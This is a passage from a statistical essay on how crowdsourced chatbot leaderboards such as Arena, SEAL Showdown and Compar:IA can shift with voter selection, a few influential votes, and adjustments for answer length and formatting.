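The extrapolation assumes that a change of voters shifts each chatbot's score independently, that the shifts follow a normal distribution, and that they would be as large in other rankings as they were for these six chatbots. The first assumption is doubtful for chatbots from one developer. If they write in a similar style, voters who like one will probably like the others, and the chatbots' scores will rise and fall together. Assuming that scores are evenly spaced probably makes the estimates too low, because the chatbots in real rankings tend to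 cluster.

Jha supports the method by resampling the real data, which moved at least one chatbot 28% of the time. That is almost exactly the figure in the table, but the match looks like a coincidence. The table assumes every gap is 4 points, while the real gaps were uneven. Applied to the real gaps, the same formula gives a chance of about 60%, and the closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping. Resampling also measures something different, since it keeps the pool difference that these particular experts and crowdworkers happened to have.

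In either case, even a very small change counts towards the chance that at least one chatbot moves. A swap between 14th and 15th place would be enough, even if the rest of the ranking stayed the same.

### Removing the most influential votes

A ranking can also depend heavily on a few individual votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two chatbots, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the scores in full. The full recalculation confirms any change they report, but the method can miss smaller sets that would also change the leader.

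In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes (0.003%) changed which model ranked first. OpenAI's GPT-4-0125-preview had been just ahead of the older GPT-4-1106-preview. The older version moved into first place after the removal of two of its losses, one to Vicuna-13b (ranked 43rd) and one to StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). Removing three votes changed which chatbots were in the top five.

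In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote's effect on a chatbot's score is proportional to the difference between the result and the predicted probability, so surprising results have the most influence. If a chatbot has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it. But for a chatbot with 5,000 votes, removing two such losses would raise the score by only about a third of a rating point, so the two GPT-4 versions must have had almost identical scores.

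Other rankings were less sensitive, but most still depended on a small share of the votes:

| Votes | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena, images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully written questions. It also ranks only six chatbots, which makes a large gap between the top chatbots more likely.

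This is a worst-case test because it removes the votes that most affect the ranking. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The results also don't show that the influential votes were wrong. An AI judge, GPT-5.1, described the two votes for the weaker chatbots as atypical. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, the study's senior author, Tamara Broderick, suggests that the voters may have misclicked or not paid attention. They may also have had good reasons for preferring those answers.

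When removing a tiny percentage of votes erases a model's lead, the result can sound more alarming than it should. Suppose A beats B in 5,100 of 10,000 votes, a lead of two standard errors. Removing 200 of A's wins, or 2% of the votes, creates a tie. With a million votes, a lead of two standard errors is 501,000 wins, and removing 0.2% of the votes is enough. The statistical evidence that A is ahead is equally strong in both cases, but a much smaller lead is detectable with more votes, and erasing a smaller lead takes a smaller share of them.

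The test can reveal fragile leads that Arena's confidence intervals miss. Huang and colleagues found cases in which the intervals put one model alone in first place, but removing a small share of votes ended its sole lead. If a few hundred voters who shared an unusual taste stopped visiting, their votes would disappear together, and the rankings could change more than random variation would suggest.

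### Shifts and gaps at the top of Arena

Jha's results give a rough idea of how far a different set of voters might shift the ratings of Arena's leading chatbots. Near a win rate of 50%, one percentage point equals about 7 rating points, so a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points in the difference between two chatbots is about 18 rating points. That figure comes from only six chatbots, so the true value could plausibly be between 11 and 44.

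The next table applies the central and highest values to gaps in Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026. The first row uses the same day's ranking for software and IT prompts, where the top two models scored 1,549 and 1,548.

| Chatbots | Gap in rating points | Chance of a swap (18 points) | Chance of a swap (44 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second, software prompts | 1 | 48% | 49% |
| First and second, all prompts | 7 | 35% | 44% |
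| First and third | 15 | 20% | 37% |
| First and fifteenth | 34 | 3% | 22% |
| First and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91 | close to 0% | 2% |

To keep first place, Gemini 4 Carbon has to stay ahead of all its rivals at once. With the central value and independent shifts, it would do so only about 45% of the time. A Google model would be more likely to stay first, since the chatbots in second and third place are also Gemini 4 models.

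Lower down, small shifts in score can change a rank considerably. Claude Fable 5.2 was in eighth place with 1,502 points. A shift of 13 points, about one standard deviation for a single chatbot, would have moved it up to third or down out of the top fifteen.

Switching from experts to crowdworkers may be a bigger or smaller change than switching from Arena's visitors to, say, a company's staff. But the gaps near the top are so small that even the lowest plausible value for the change, 11 points, would give the second-placed chatbot about a one in four chance of overtaking the first. First place therefore depends on the particular set of voters and prompts, as do most differences of a few places within the top fifteen.

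Broad tiers are much more stable. Even with the highest value, a chatbot 91 points behind the leader would have only a 2% chance of overtaking it, and Granite 4.1 8B, 222 points behind, would have almost none. HUMAINE's results fit this pattern, since Magistral fell from first among young Americans to tenth of 28 among older Britons but stayed in the upper half. Hugging Face's article on the first release also concluded that differences between groups were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

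Some platforms already advise readers not to rely on exact ranks. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's comparison site, warns that the site's ranking depends on who uses it and what they ask, and describes the positions as "indicative rather than definitive".

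## Who chooses to vote, and how far can that move a ranking?

Unlike the people a polling company chooses to question, Arena's voters are self-selected. They decide to visit the site and choose what to ask, then some of them vote, and a few vote repeatedly. People who stop at any of these stages may have different preferences from those who continue, and the ranking lacks the votes they would have cast.

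### Who visits and what they ask

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues expected most of the site's users to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest language models, and warned that this could bias the results. The site had received just over a million visitors in total by March 2024. By mid-2026 it had more than 10 million a month, according to Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. Felicis, a venture capital firm that has invested in Arena, writes that the users come from 150 countries but doesn't say how many come from each.

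The language of the prompts is better documented. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed two sets of votes that Arena had released. English made up 54% of comparisons from summer 2024 and 53% of those from April to July 2025, down from 77% in the founders' early data. The released sets may not have the same mix of languages as the full set of votes.

Much less is known about the visitors. Arena's founding paper, FAQ and company announcements give no figures for age, education or occupation, and there seems to be no public survey of its visitors.

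The visitors ask about a wide range of topics, but they ask about mathematics and programming more often than ChatGPT users do. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, and the largest, word play, made up 1% of the prompts. Caoui had an AI sort the English prompts into the categories that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT conversations. Mathematics and programming made up 21% of the Arena prompts. Among ChatGPT users, that share fell from 12% in 2024 to 5.1% in 2025. It also fell on Arena, from 25% to 17%.

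The mix of prompts matters because a chatbot's lead over another depends on the subject. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% on film recommendations. If GPT-4 won at the first rate on all technical prompts and at the second rate on all others, it would lead by about 88 rating points with Arena's 21% of technical prompts and by about 38 points with ChatGPT's 5.1%. These two topics are extremes, so the real effect of the mix would be smaller.

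### Who votes, and how often

Arena collects far fewer votes than it hosts conversations. Angelopoulos counts more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about 12 votes per hundred conversations. Mexico Business News' *LMArena Hits US$1.7 Billion Valuation After Series A Round* reports about 60 million conversations a month in early 2026, and Felicis reports 4 million comparisons a month, which gives about 7 comparisons per hundred conversations. Both ratios include conversations with a single chatbot, where people usually have nothing to vote on.

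LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* (2025) provides the closest thing to a voting rate for anonymous comparisons. It mentions over 3 million votes and "tens of millions" of pairs shown to users. If the site had shown 20 million pairs, about 15% would have led to a vote, and the share would be lower with more pairs. Most people who see two anonymous answers therefore seem to leave without voting.

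Visitors read both answers before deciding whether to vote, so the answers may affect who leaves without voting. Suppose 60 of every 100 visitors prefer A's answer and 40 prefer B's. Those who prefer A are mostly satisfied, so only 10% of them vote, compared with 15% of those who prefer B. Each chatbot then gets six votes, and A's lead of 70 rating points disappears. Arena could check for this by comparing how often each chatbot's comparisons end without a vote. The public voting record can't show it, because it contains only the comparisons that people voted on.

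Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes on unchanged chatbots between May 2023 and August 2024. These roughly 4,000 identifiers cast about 70 votes each, while the others averaged 2.5. If each identifier belonged to one person with fixed tastes, the 1.26 million votes would measure the average taste no more precisely than one vote each from about 72,000 people.

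A small group of frequent voters can therefore affect the result. If the most frequent 1% of voters chose chatbot A 60% of the time and everyone else were evenly divided, A would lead by about 15 rating points, compared with less than one point if every person counted once. Voting repeatedly could also help someone manipulate the ranking.

Within the same month and on the same pair of chatbots, people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 percentage points more likely to vote "both are bad". It is unknown whether these frequent voters also favour different chatbots. The votes released for 2025 identify sessions rather than people, so outside researchers can't use them to update the 22% figure.

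### How a tiny correlation becomes a large error

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for the error of a self-selected sample, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Applied to a pair of chatbots, it is:

A's win rate among voters − A's win rate in the whole population = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that votes. The standard deviation σ measures how much preferences vary, and is 0.5 when half the population prefers each chatbot. ρ is the correlation between whether a person votes and whether they prefer A.

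The formula is exact and follows from the definition of a correlation. Suppose each person gets two numbers. The first is 1 if they vote and 0 if they don't, and the second is 1 if they prefer A and 0 if they prefer B. The error equals the covariance of the two numbers, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the first number is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives Meng's formula.

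If there are a billion chatbot users and a million of them vote once each, f is 0.001 and the square root is 31.6. The table shows the results for three assumed correlations when half of all users prefer one chatbot and half prefer the other.

| Correlation | Voters per 10,000 people who prefer A | Voters per 10,000 people who prefer B | A's win rate | A's apparent lead | Equally accurate random sample |
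|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0 points | about 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 51.6% | 11 points | about 1,000 |
| 0.005 | 11.6 | 8.4 | 57.9% | 55 points | about 40 |

A correlation of 0.005 between preferring A and voting is more substantial than it looks, because with so few voters it could not exceed 0.032 even if all of them preferred A. Collecting ten million votes instead of one million would not reduce the error if people who prefer A were still 1.4 times as likely to vote as others.

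If people who prefer chatbot A cast r times as many votes per person as people who prefer chatbot B, A gains 400 × log₁₀(r) Elo points relative to B. The error for a single pair depends only on this ratio. A ratio of 1.04 is enough to produce the 7-point gap between first and second place in Arena's text ranking of November 2026. The 34 points between first and fifteenth would take a ratio of 1.22, and the 222 points between the leader and Granite 4.1 8B would take 3.6.

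Modest differences at several stages multiply. If people who prefer A are 10% more likely to visit than people who prefer B, 10% more likely to vote once there, and cast 10% more votes each, they are overrepresented in the votes by a factor of 1.33, and A gains 50 points.

No one has measured these correlations for chatbot votes, so the values in the table are assumptions. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part in surveys before the 2016 US presidential election and supporting Donald Trump. The table's range of 11 to 55 points is close to the earlier rough estimate of 11 to 44 points for switching between experts and crowdworkers.

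*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) checked surveys of American adults against official counts of people who had received a first Covid-19 dose. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, yet in May 2021 it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, overestimated it by 14 points. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people a week, run by Axios and Ipsos, gave reliable estimates.

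In Meng's formula, the Facebook survey's error corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.01. Bradley and colleagues showed that an estimate from its 250,000 responses could be as inaccurate as one from ten randomly chosen people. Willingness to answer a health survey may be more closely related to being vaccinated than voting on Arena is to preferring particular chatbots. But Arena's rankings can't be checked for a similar error, because there is no official count of chatbot preferences.

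### Reweighting the votes

Pollsters usually try to correct an unbalanced sample by post-stratification, which reweights each group's results to match its share of the target population. For a ranking, it would work as follows:

1. Choose a target population and some characteristics whose shares in it are known, such as age and country.
2. Sort the voters into groups by those characteristics.
3. Calculate each chatbot's results within each group.
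4. Multiply each group's results by its share of the target population, and add them up.

Suppose 80% of the voters are under 35, but only 40% of the target population is. Younger voters choose A over B 60% of the time, and older voters choose A 45% of the time. A's raw win rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%, a lead of 49 rating points. Reweighting the votes to match the target population's ages lowers it to 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 45% = 51%, a lead of 7 points.

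This is correct only if voters and non-voters of the same age have the same preferences on average. Perhaps the young people who visit Arena are mostly programmers, and only 50% of all young people prefer A. If the older voters are typical of their age group, A's true win rate is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 45% = 47%, and B is ahead by 21 rating points. Reweighting has removed most of the error but still ranks A first. Meng's formula also applies within each age group, and each group has its own correlation, which weighting by age does not change.

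The vaccination surveys had this problem. The Census Bureau weighted Household Pulse by age, sex, education, race and state, but its estimate of the vaccination rate was still 14 percentage points too high. Vaccinated people must have been more likely to respond than unvaccinated people with the same recorded characteristics.

Dividing voters into finer groups helps if the added characteristic explains the remaining difference. In the example, a question about occupation would separate the programmers from other young people. But a platform can weight only by characteristics it records, and it must know how common each one is in the target population.

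Arena could weight votes by language or topic without asking voters anything about themselves. Caoui weights by topic to estimate how much the improvement in chatbots between 2024 and 2025 was worth to ordinary users. He uses Arena's votes to estimate what people value in answers to each kind of prompt, then averages over the mix of prompts that ChatGPT users write. This corrects for Arena's surplus of mathematics and programming prompts, but not for its voters, who he suspects notice subtler differences in quality and formatting than most people do.

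### The same chatbots, judged by different people

If two groups judge the same answers, differences in their prompts can't affect the comparison. In a small test of this kind, Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled 160 crowdsourced matchups between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker chatbots, and had graduate students at Berkeley judge the same answers without knowing which chatbots had written them.

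| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against | Arena voters | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Arena voters and experts agreed on 73–83% of the comparisons, while the two experts agreed with each other on 79–90%. The founders took this as evidence that the votes were of decent quality. Both the voters and the experts put GPT-4-Turbo ahead, but its lead was 66 to 167 rating points larger with the experts. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement to ordinary voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The experts were also told to check facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison, so the larger lead may come from how they judged rather than who they were.

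SEAL Showdown provides a larger comparison, though with different prompts. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking built from votes inside the company's own chat application. The application occasionally offers a user two anonymous answers, one from the chatbot they are already using and one from a rival. The user can decline before seeing either answer, so that decision can't depend on how good the answers are.

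Scale AI publishes much more about its voters than Arena does. Its voters have a median age of 31, and 89% have a college degree. About a third are in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. About 60% have made three or fewer comparisons, and people with fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95% of the total. Scale AI concludes that these are casual users rather than enthusiasts. Their prompts fit that description, as 12.4% are about programming and most require no more than school or undergraduate knowledge.

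The voters are far from a cross-section of the public. Only 5.1% have no education beyond high school. If such people made up 40% of a target population, each of their votes would have to count almost eight times to match that share. With that weighting, 100,000 votes would provide only as much information as about 28,000 from a balanced sample.

Scale AI's ranking of September 2025 covered 13 entries, with OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat first and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 second. A preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the seventh-highest score, 53 points behind the leader. Among HUMAINE's paid participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. Scale AI's statistical adjustments, rather than differences between the voters, explain at least part of this gap. Gemini also led Scale AI's ranking before the company corrected for answer length, formatting and loading time. The correction for length had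 the largest effect, because Gemini's answers tended to be long.

The platforms also differ in other ways:

| | Arena | SEAL Showdown | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people come to vote | They visit a public site | Scale AI asks registered users during ordinary chats | Prolific recruits and pays them |
| Chatbots compared | Mostly two that the site draws | The one in use and a rival | Two anonymous chatbots |
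| When they judge | After any number of turns | In the middle of a conversation | After at least three turns |
| Verdicts besides a winner | "Tie", "both are bad" | "Both good", "both bad" | "Tie" |
| Main adjustments to the scores | Style of the answers | Style, loading time and which chatbot was in use | Census weights |

The platforms may also run different versions of a chatbot or use different settings, and a chatbot's rank depends on which others are included. The difference between two of these rankings therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of self-selection. A cleaner test would show a recruited panel a random sample of Arena's saved comparisons and score both sets of votes with the same formula. Panel members would still have agreed to join, but not out of an interest in comparing chatbots.

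### Should heavy users count for more?

Arena presents its openness as a strength. It says in its FAQ that the best evaluations reflect diversity and lived experience as well as expert opinion. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* describes voters as "real people shaping how AI is measured" and promises tests that match how people actually use AI. The company has also argued that anonymous answers, changing prompts and a changing group of users reduce bias.

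Much of this is persuasive. Hiding the names keeps a brand's reputation from influencing the vote. Visitors who bring their own tasks know what they need, whereas paid participants may have to invent something to ask. Angelopoulos goes further and compares the site to a democracy, in which voting is "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". Elections also have turnout problems, but unlike Arena, they define who may vote and give each person one vote.

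A better argument for Arena's voters is that they may be the right population for some purposes. Caoui describes them as probable power users, who account for a considerable share of chatbot use and whose preferences probably influence what developers build. If a company wants as many of its chatbot's conversations as possible to go well, it should weight each conversation equally, which gives more weight to people who have more of them.

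Whether a ranking counts people or conversations can decide which chatbot wins. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, ten heavy users have 50 conversations a week each and ninety light users have five. If 70% of the heavy users and 40% of the light users prefer chatbot A, only 43% of the people prefer A, but they have 56% of the conversations.

A person's share of Arena votes may not match their share of chatbot conversations. Someone who works with a chatbot all day may never visit Arena, while a person who votes there 70 times may just be curious about new releases. Arena could at least show how much its most frequent voters affect the ranking by publishing a second one that gives every voter the same total weight.

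## Do votes reward the substance of an answer or its presentation?

An examiner may give a neatly written history essay a higher mark than the same essay in a scrawl. Testing researchers call the skill an exam is meant to measure the construct, and they call differences in marks that come from anything else construct-irrelevant variance. Handwriting is irrelevant in a history exam, though it would be the construct in a calligraphy course.

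Chatbot answers also differ in presentation. Some are long, with headings, bold type, bulleted lists and emoji, while others make the same points in two plain paragraphs. Whether these differences are relevant depends on what a platform is meant to measure. If the aim is to learn which answer people choose, anything that influences the choice is relevant, and a vote won by a neat table is as valid as one won by a correct fact. If the aim is to learn which chatbot reasons better, the table may be irrelevant. The aim could also be to learn which answer people would choose if they noticed every mistake, in which case presentation would count only as far as well-informed readers value it.

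The platforms have different aims. *compar:IA* says the French site's ranking reflects users' relative preferences rather than performance on particular tasks. Scale AI adjusts its scores for style because it wants to measure preferences about "core model capabilities".

### Subtracting style from the scores

Arena's adjustment is called style control. The research group LMSYS, which then ran the site, introduced it in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes four extra terms in the Bradley–Terry formula:

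log-odds that A wins = (θA − θB) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z terms compare the two answers' length in tokens (the word fragments that chatbots process) and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each term is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts, then rescaled to standard deviations. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. Fitting the formula to the votes gives both the coefficients γ and the chatbots' scores, so the scores are adjusted for these differences in style.

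Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If two chatbots were otherwise evenly matched, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of the time. If chatbot A led B by 0.3 log-odds units, or 52 rating points, and A's answers were usually one standard deviation longer, style control would attribute 0.249 of those units to length and leave A only about 9 points ahead.

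The first adjusted ranking had the same leader but reordered many of the models below it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th.

In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the features it tested, using an AI to classify tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". When LMArena adjusted the rankings for these features, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

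Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. The search ranking has shown unadjusted scores by default since August 2025, because Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

### What wins votes on Compar:IA

The most detailed study of style in chatbot votes uses French data. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, the platform Zilinskas works for. They reconstructed the text each voter had seen before voting, because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote. Their main formatting analysis covers 116 chatbots.

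They measured five kinds of formatting, then added length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for an answer that had one standard deviation more of a given feature than its rival. All the estimates control for which chatbots wrote the answers.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
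|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. A long answer usually has more lists and more bold type, so the regression divides the effect among them, and each estimate depends on which other features it includes. The 11.0% estimate for bold type corresponds to about 18 rating points. The estimate for length was +8.3%.

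The estimate for vocabulary variety was larger, at +16.8%. Zilinskas and colleagues measured the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, so answer length barely affects the measure. An answer with more varied vocabulary may be better written, or it may just use more technical terms for its subject.

Bold type mattered less in longer conversations. In the full model, its estimate was +15.8% when people voted after one message and +3.1% when they voted after several, while the estimate for vocabulary hardly changed. People may rely less on formatting once they have seen how a chatbot responds to corrections. But people choose whether to continue, so those who voted later may have had different tasks or different tastes.

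These features barely help to predict a vote. With the chatbots' identities and formatting, the model predicted 63.5% of votes correctly, and adding length and language raised that only to 64.2%. Small effects can still rearrange a ranking if a chatbot's answers consistently share the same style. Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026, turning on the site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

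Zilinskas and colleagues then checked whether the adjustment brought the ranking closer to tests that don't depend on anyone's preferences. They calculated rank correlations with seven such tests, including these four:

| Test | Chatbots in both | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (a broad index) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
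| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The ranking adjusted for formatting had a slightly lower correlation than the raw one on all seven tests. None of these differences is statistically convincing, and the comparison with the Epoch index leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the chatbots that moved furthest on the live site. The results therefore don't support the idea that the adjustment reveals a chatbot's true ability, but they don't show that it does harm either. Correlations with Arena's rankings rose slightly after the adjustment, again by too little to be convincing.

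### Why more votes can't settle the dispute

Defenders of style control argue that people mistake polish for quality. Through a halo effect, a confident answer with tidy headings may look well researched even if it is wrong, and scores that aren't adjusted for style reward that mistake. Critics argue that structure is part of a good answer. A person following a recipe needs numbered steps, so a chatbot that provides them deserves the vote. On this view, removing the effect of lists also removes some of the quality that the ranking should measure.

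Suppose chatbot A uses more headings than B and wins 60% of their contests, and the regression attributes half of A's lead to the headings. Readers may have found the answers with headings easier to use. They may have taken the headings as a sign of care and missed errors in the text. Or they may have ignored the headings and voted for thorough answers, which is where A tends to use headings. Each explanation can produce the same votes, and so the same coefficient, however many votes the platform collects.

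LMSYS acknowledged this problem when it introduced style control. It gave the example of a chatbot that explains its reasoning step by step, which can make an answer both longer and more often correct. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which proposed a similar correction for an automated benchmark, treats length as an undesirable mediator, an unwanted route by which a chatbot gains votes. That judgement about length is an assumption of the regression.

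Scale AI found that its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and suggests that they associate a long wait with careful work. It subtracts this effect from its scores. With this correction alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second place to seventh. But such versions also did better on difficult prompts, and reasoning takes time, so the correction may also remove some of the benefit of the reasoning.

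The regression also depends on each chatbot varying its style from answer to answer. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that chatbots have characteristic formatting, with ChatGPT putting key points in bold within numbered lists and Claude using simpler lists. If a chatbot's formatting never varied, the regression couldn't separate its style from its other qualities. Because each chatbot has its own score, the style coefficients come from variation among its answers, but style control also uses them to adjust for lasting differences between chatbots. If chatbots use more bold type in answers with more substance, a chatbot that uses it regardless of substance could lose too many points.

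A regression can better separate substance from presentation if it includes a measure of correctness. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) used an AI judge to score the accuracy of both answers in 128,317 English-language Arena comparisons. Voters valued accuracy most, but style still mattered after controlling for accuracy. Votes therefore seem to reward both substance and presentation. However, the AI's scores are an imperfect measure of accuracy. A second AI judge agreed with the first on whether accuracy was low, middling or high for about 81% of answers, and polish could influence both judges as it does people.

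### Experiments that could decide

A platform could remove the headings and bold type from a saved answer, then show the original and the plain version to randomly chosen voters against the same rival. Any difference in win rate would come from the formatting. In 2024, LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials of length and formatting. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending that ranking platforms run such an experiment.

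Changing the format would show whether formatting wins votes, but not whether it deserves them. Two further experiments would help with that:

| Experiment | If formatting helps readers | If formatting misleads readers |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the format | The formatted version wins more votes | The formatted version wins more votes |
| Ask people to use the answer, for example to find a fact or complete a task | They do better with the formatted version | They do no better |
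| Mark every factual error before people vote | The formatted version keeps its advantage | Its advantage shrinks |

For example, a formatted answer might win 58% of votes against an unformatted version of the same answer when readers judge the facts themselves, but only 51% when the errors are marked. Most of its advantage would then have come from readers' beliefs about accuracy. Both effects could also exist at once, and the experiments would measure the size of each.

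*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. This suggests that polish can outweigh accuracy, though the raters may have noticed some errors and considered them minor. Replacing the overall verdict with separate ratings for different qualities significantly improved evaluations by AI judges, especially for factual accuracy, but not those by crowdworkers. A separate question about accuracy may do little to help raters who haven't noticed the error.

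*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) came closer to changing presentation alone. Raters compared scientific texts written by people with versions that a language model had reworded. They tended to find the reworded texts clearer and more exciting, but they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases and had no clear preference in many others. The experiment changed wording rather than headings or lists, and rewording can also change what a text says.

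Research on teaching materials supports the view that structure is useful. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of cues such as headings and typographical emphasis, covering 103 studies and 12,201 participants. On average, learners who had these cues remembered more, applied what they had learned better, and reported less mental effort. However, they were studying a lesson, not choosing between two answers that might contain errors.

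### One coefficient for many tastes

Style control treats all voters as having the same taste for length and formatting. In the rewording experiment, however, some raters clearly found the human texts more trustworthy and authentic, while others strongly preferred the reworded ones.

Specialists may also judge presentation differently from the general public. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers had judged answers to scientific questions. Longer answers had no significant advantage. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, although citing a wider range of sources helped slightly. When four AI models judged answers to the same questions, two of them, Gemma and Qwen, strongly favoured longer ones. The contrast with Arena could also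 come from the questions, since people may want more concise answers about research than about other subjects.

Fradkin and colleagues estimated that Arena's voters differ in how much they value length, tables and accuracy. In their simulation of ten chatbots, the best chatbot for 53% of users was different from the best one for the average user. But they treated each vote separately instead of following people across votes, and inferred the spread of tastes from the overall pattern of choices. They assumed that tastes for style follow a normal distribution, and the 53% depends heavily on that assumption.

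If tastes do vary, style control adjusts only for the average taste, and how often a chatbot wins still depends on who is voting. Suppose chatbots A and B are equal except that A uses more bold type, by one standard deviation. Half the voters like bold type, with a coefficient of 0.4, and half dislike it, with a coefficient of −0.2. The regression estimates an average coefficient of about 0.1 and subtracts it, which gives the two chatbots equal scores. Yet the first group still picks A 60% of the time and the second group 45% of the time. If the two coefficients were 0.3 and −0.3, the average would be zero, and the regression would show no effect of formatting even though it influenced both groups.

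Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so that readers can see how much a chatbot's position depends on presentation. In the example with coefficients of 0.4 and −0.2, A would lead by about 17 rating points in the raw ranking and have no lead in the adjusted one. But A should be 69 points ahead for voters who like bold type and 35 points behind for voters who dislike it, so neither ranking would suit either group.

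## What does a single score stand for when voters disagree?

Suppose 60% of voters strongly prefer chatbot A to chatbot B and pick it 88% of the time. The other 40% prefer B just as strongly. A wins 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 12% = 57.6% of the votes and leads by about 53 rating points. It would have the same lead if every voter mildly preferred A and picked it 57.6% of the time.

A company choosing a chatbot for its staff should treat these two cases differently. If everyone mildly prefers A, the company can buy A for everyone, and would lose little even if it bought B. If the staff are divided, buying A leaves 40% of them with a chatbot they would reject 88% of the time, so it would be better to offer both. Having each person compare A and B twice could distinguish the cases, because they would make the same choice both times 79% of the time if the staff are divided, but only 51% of the time if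 everyone mildly prefers A. Arena rarely has repeated votes on the same pair from one person.

These two groups disagree with each other much more than the age groups, or the experts and crowdworkers, that researchers have compared. But an average also hides smaller disagreements, and the kind of average matters when a ranking has more than two chatbots.

### An average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what Bradley–Terry scores mean when the votes come from a mixed population. They call anything that influences a choice but is missing from the data, such as who the voter is, "hidden context". They proved that when hidden context affects the votes, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule.

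In a Borda count election, voters rank all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. The equivalent score for a chatbot is the average of its win rates against each of the others.

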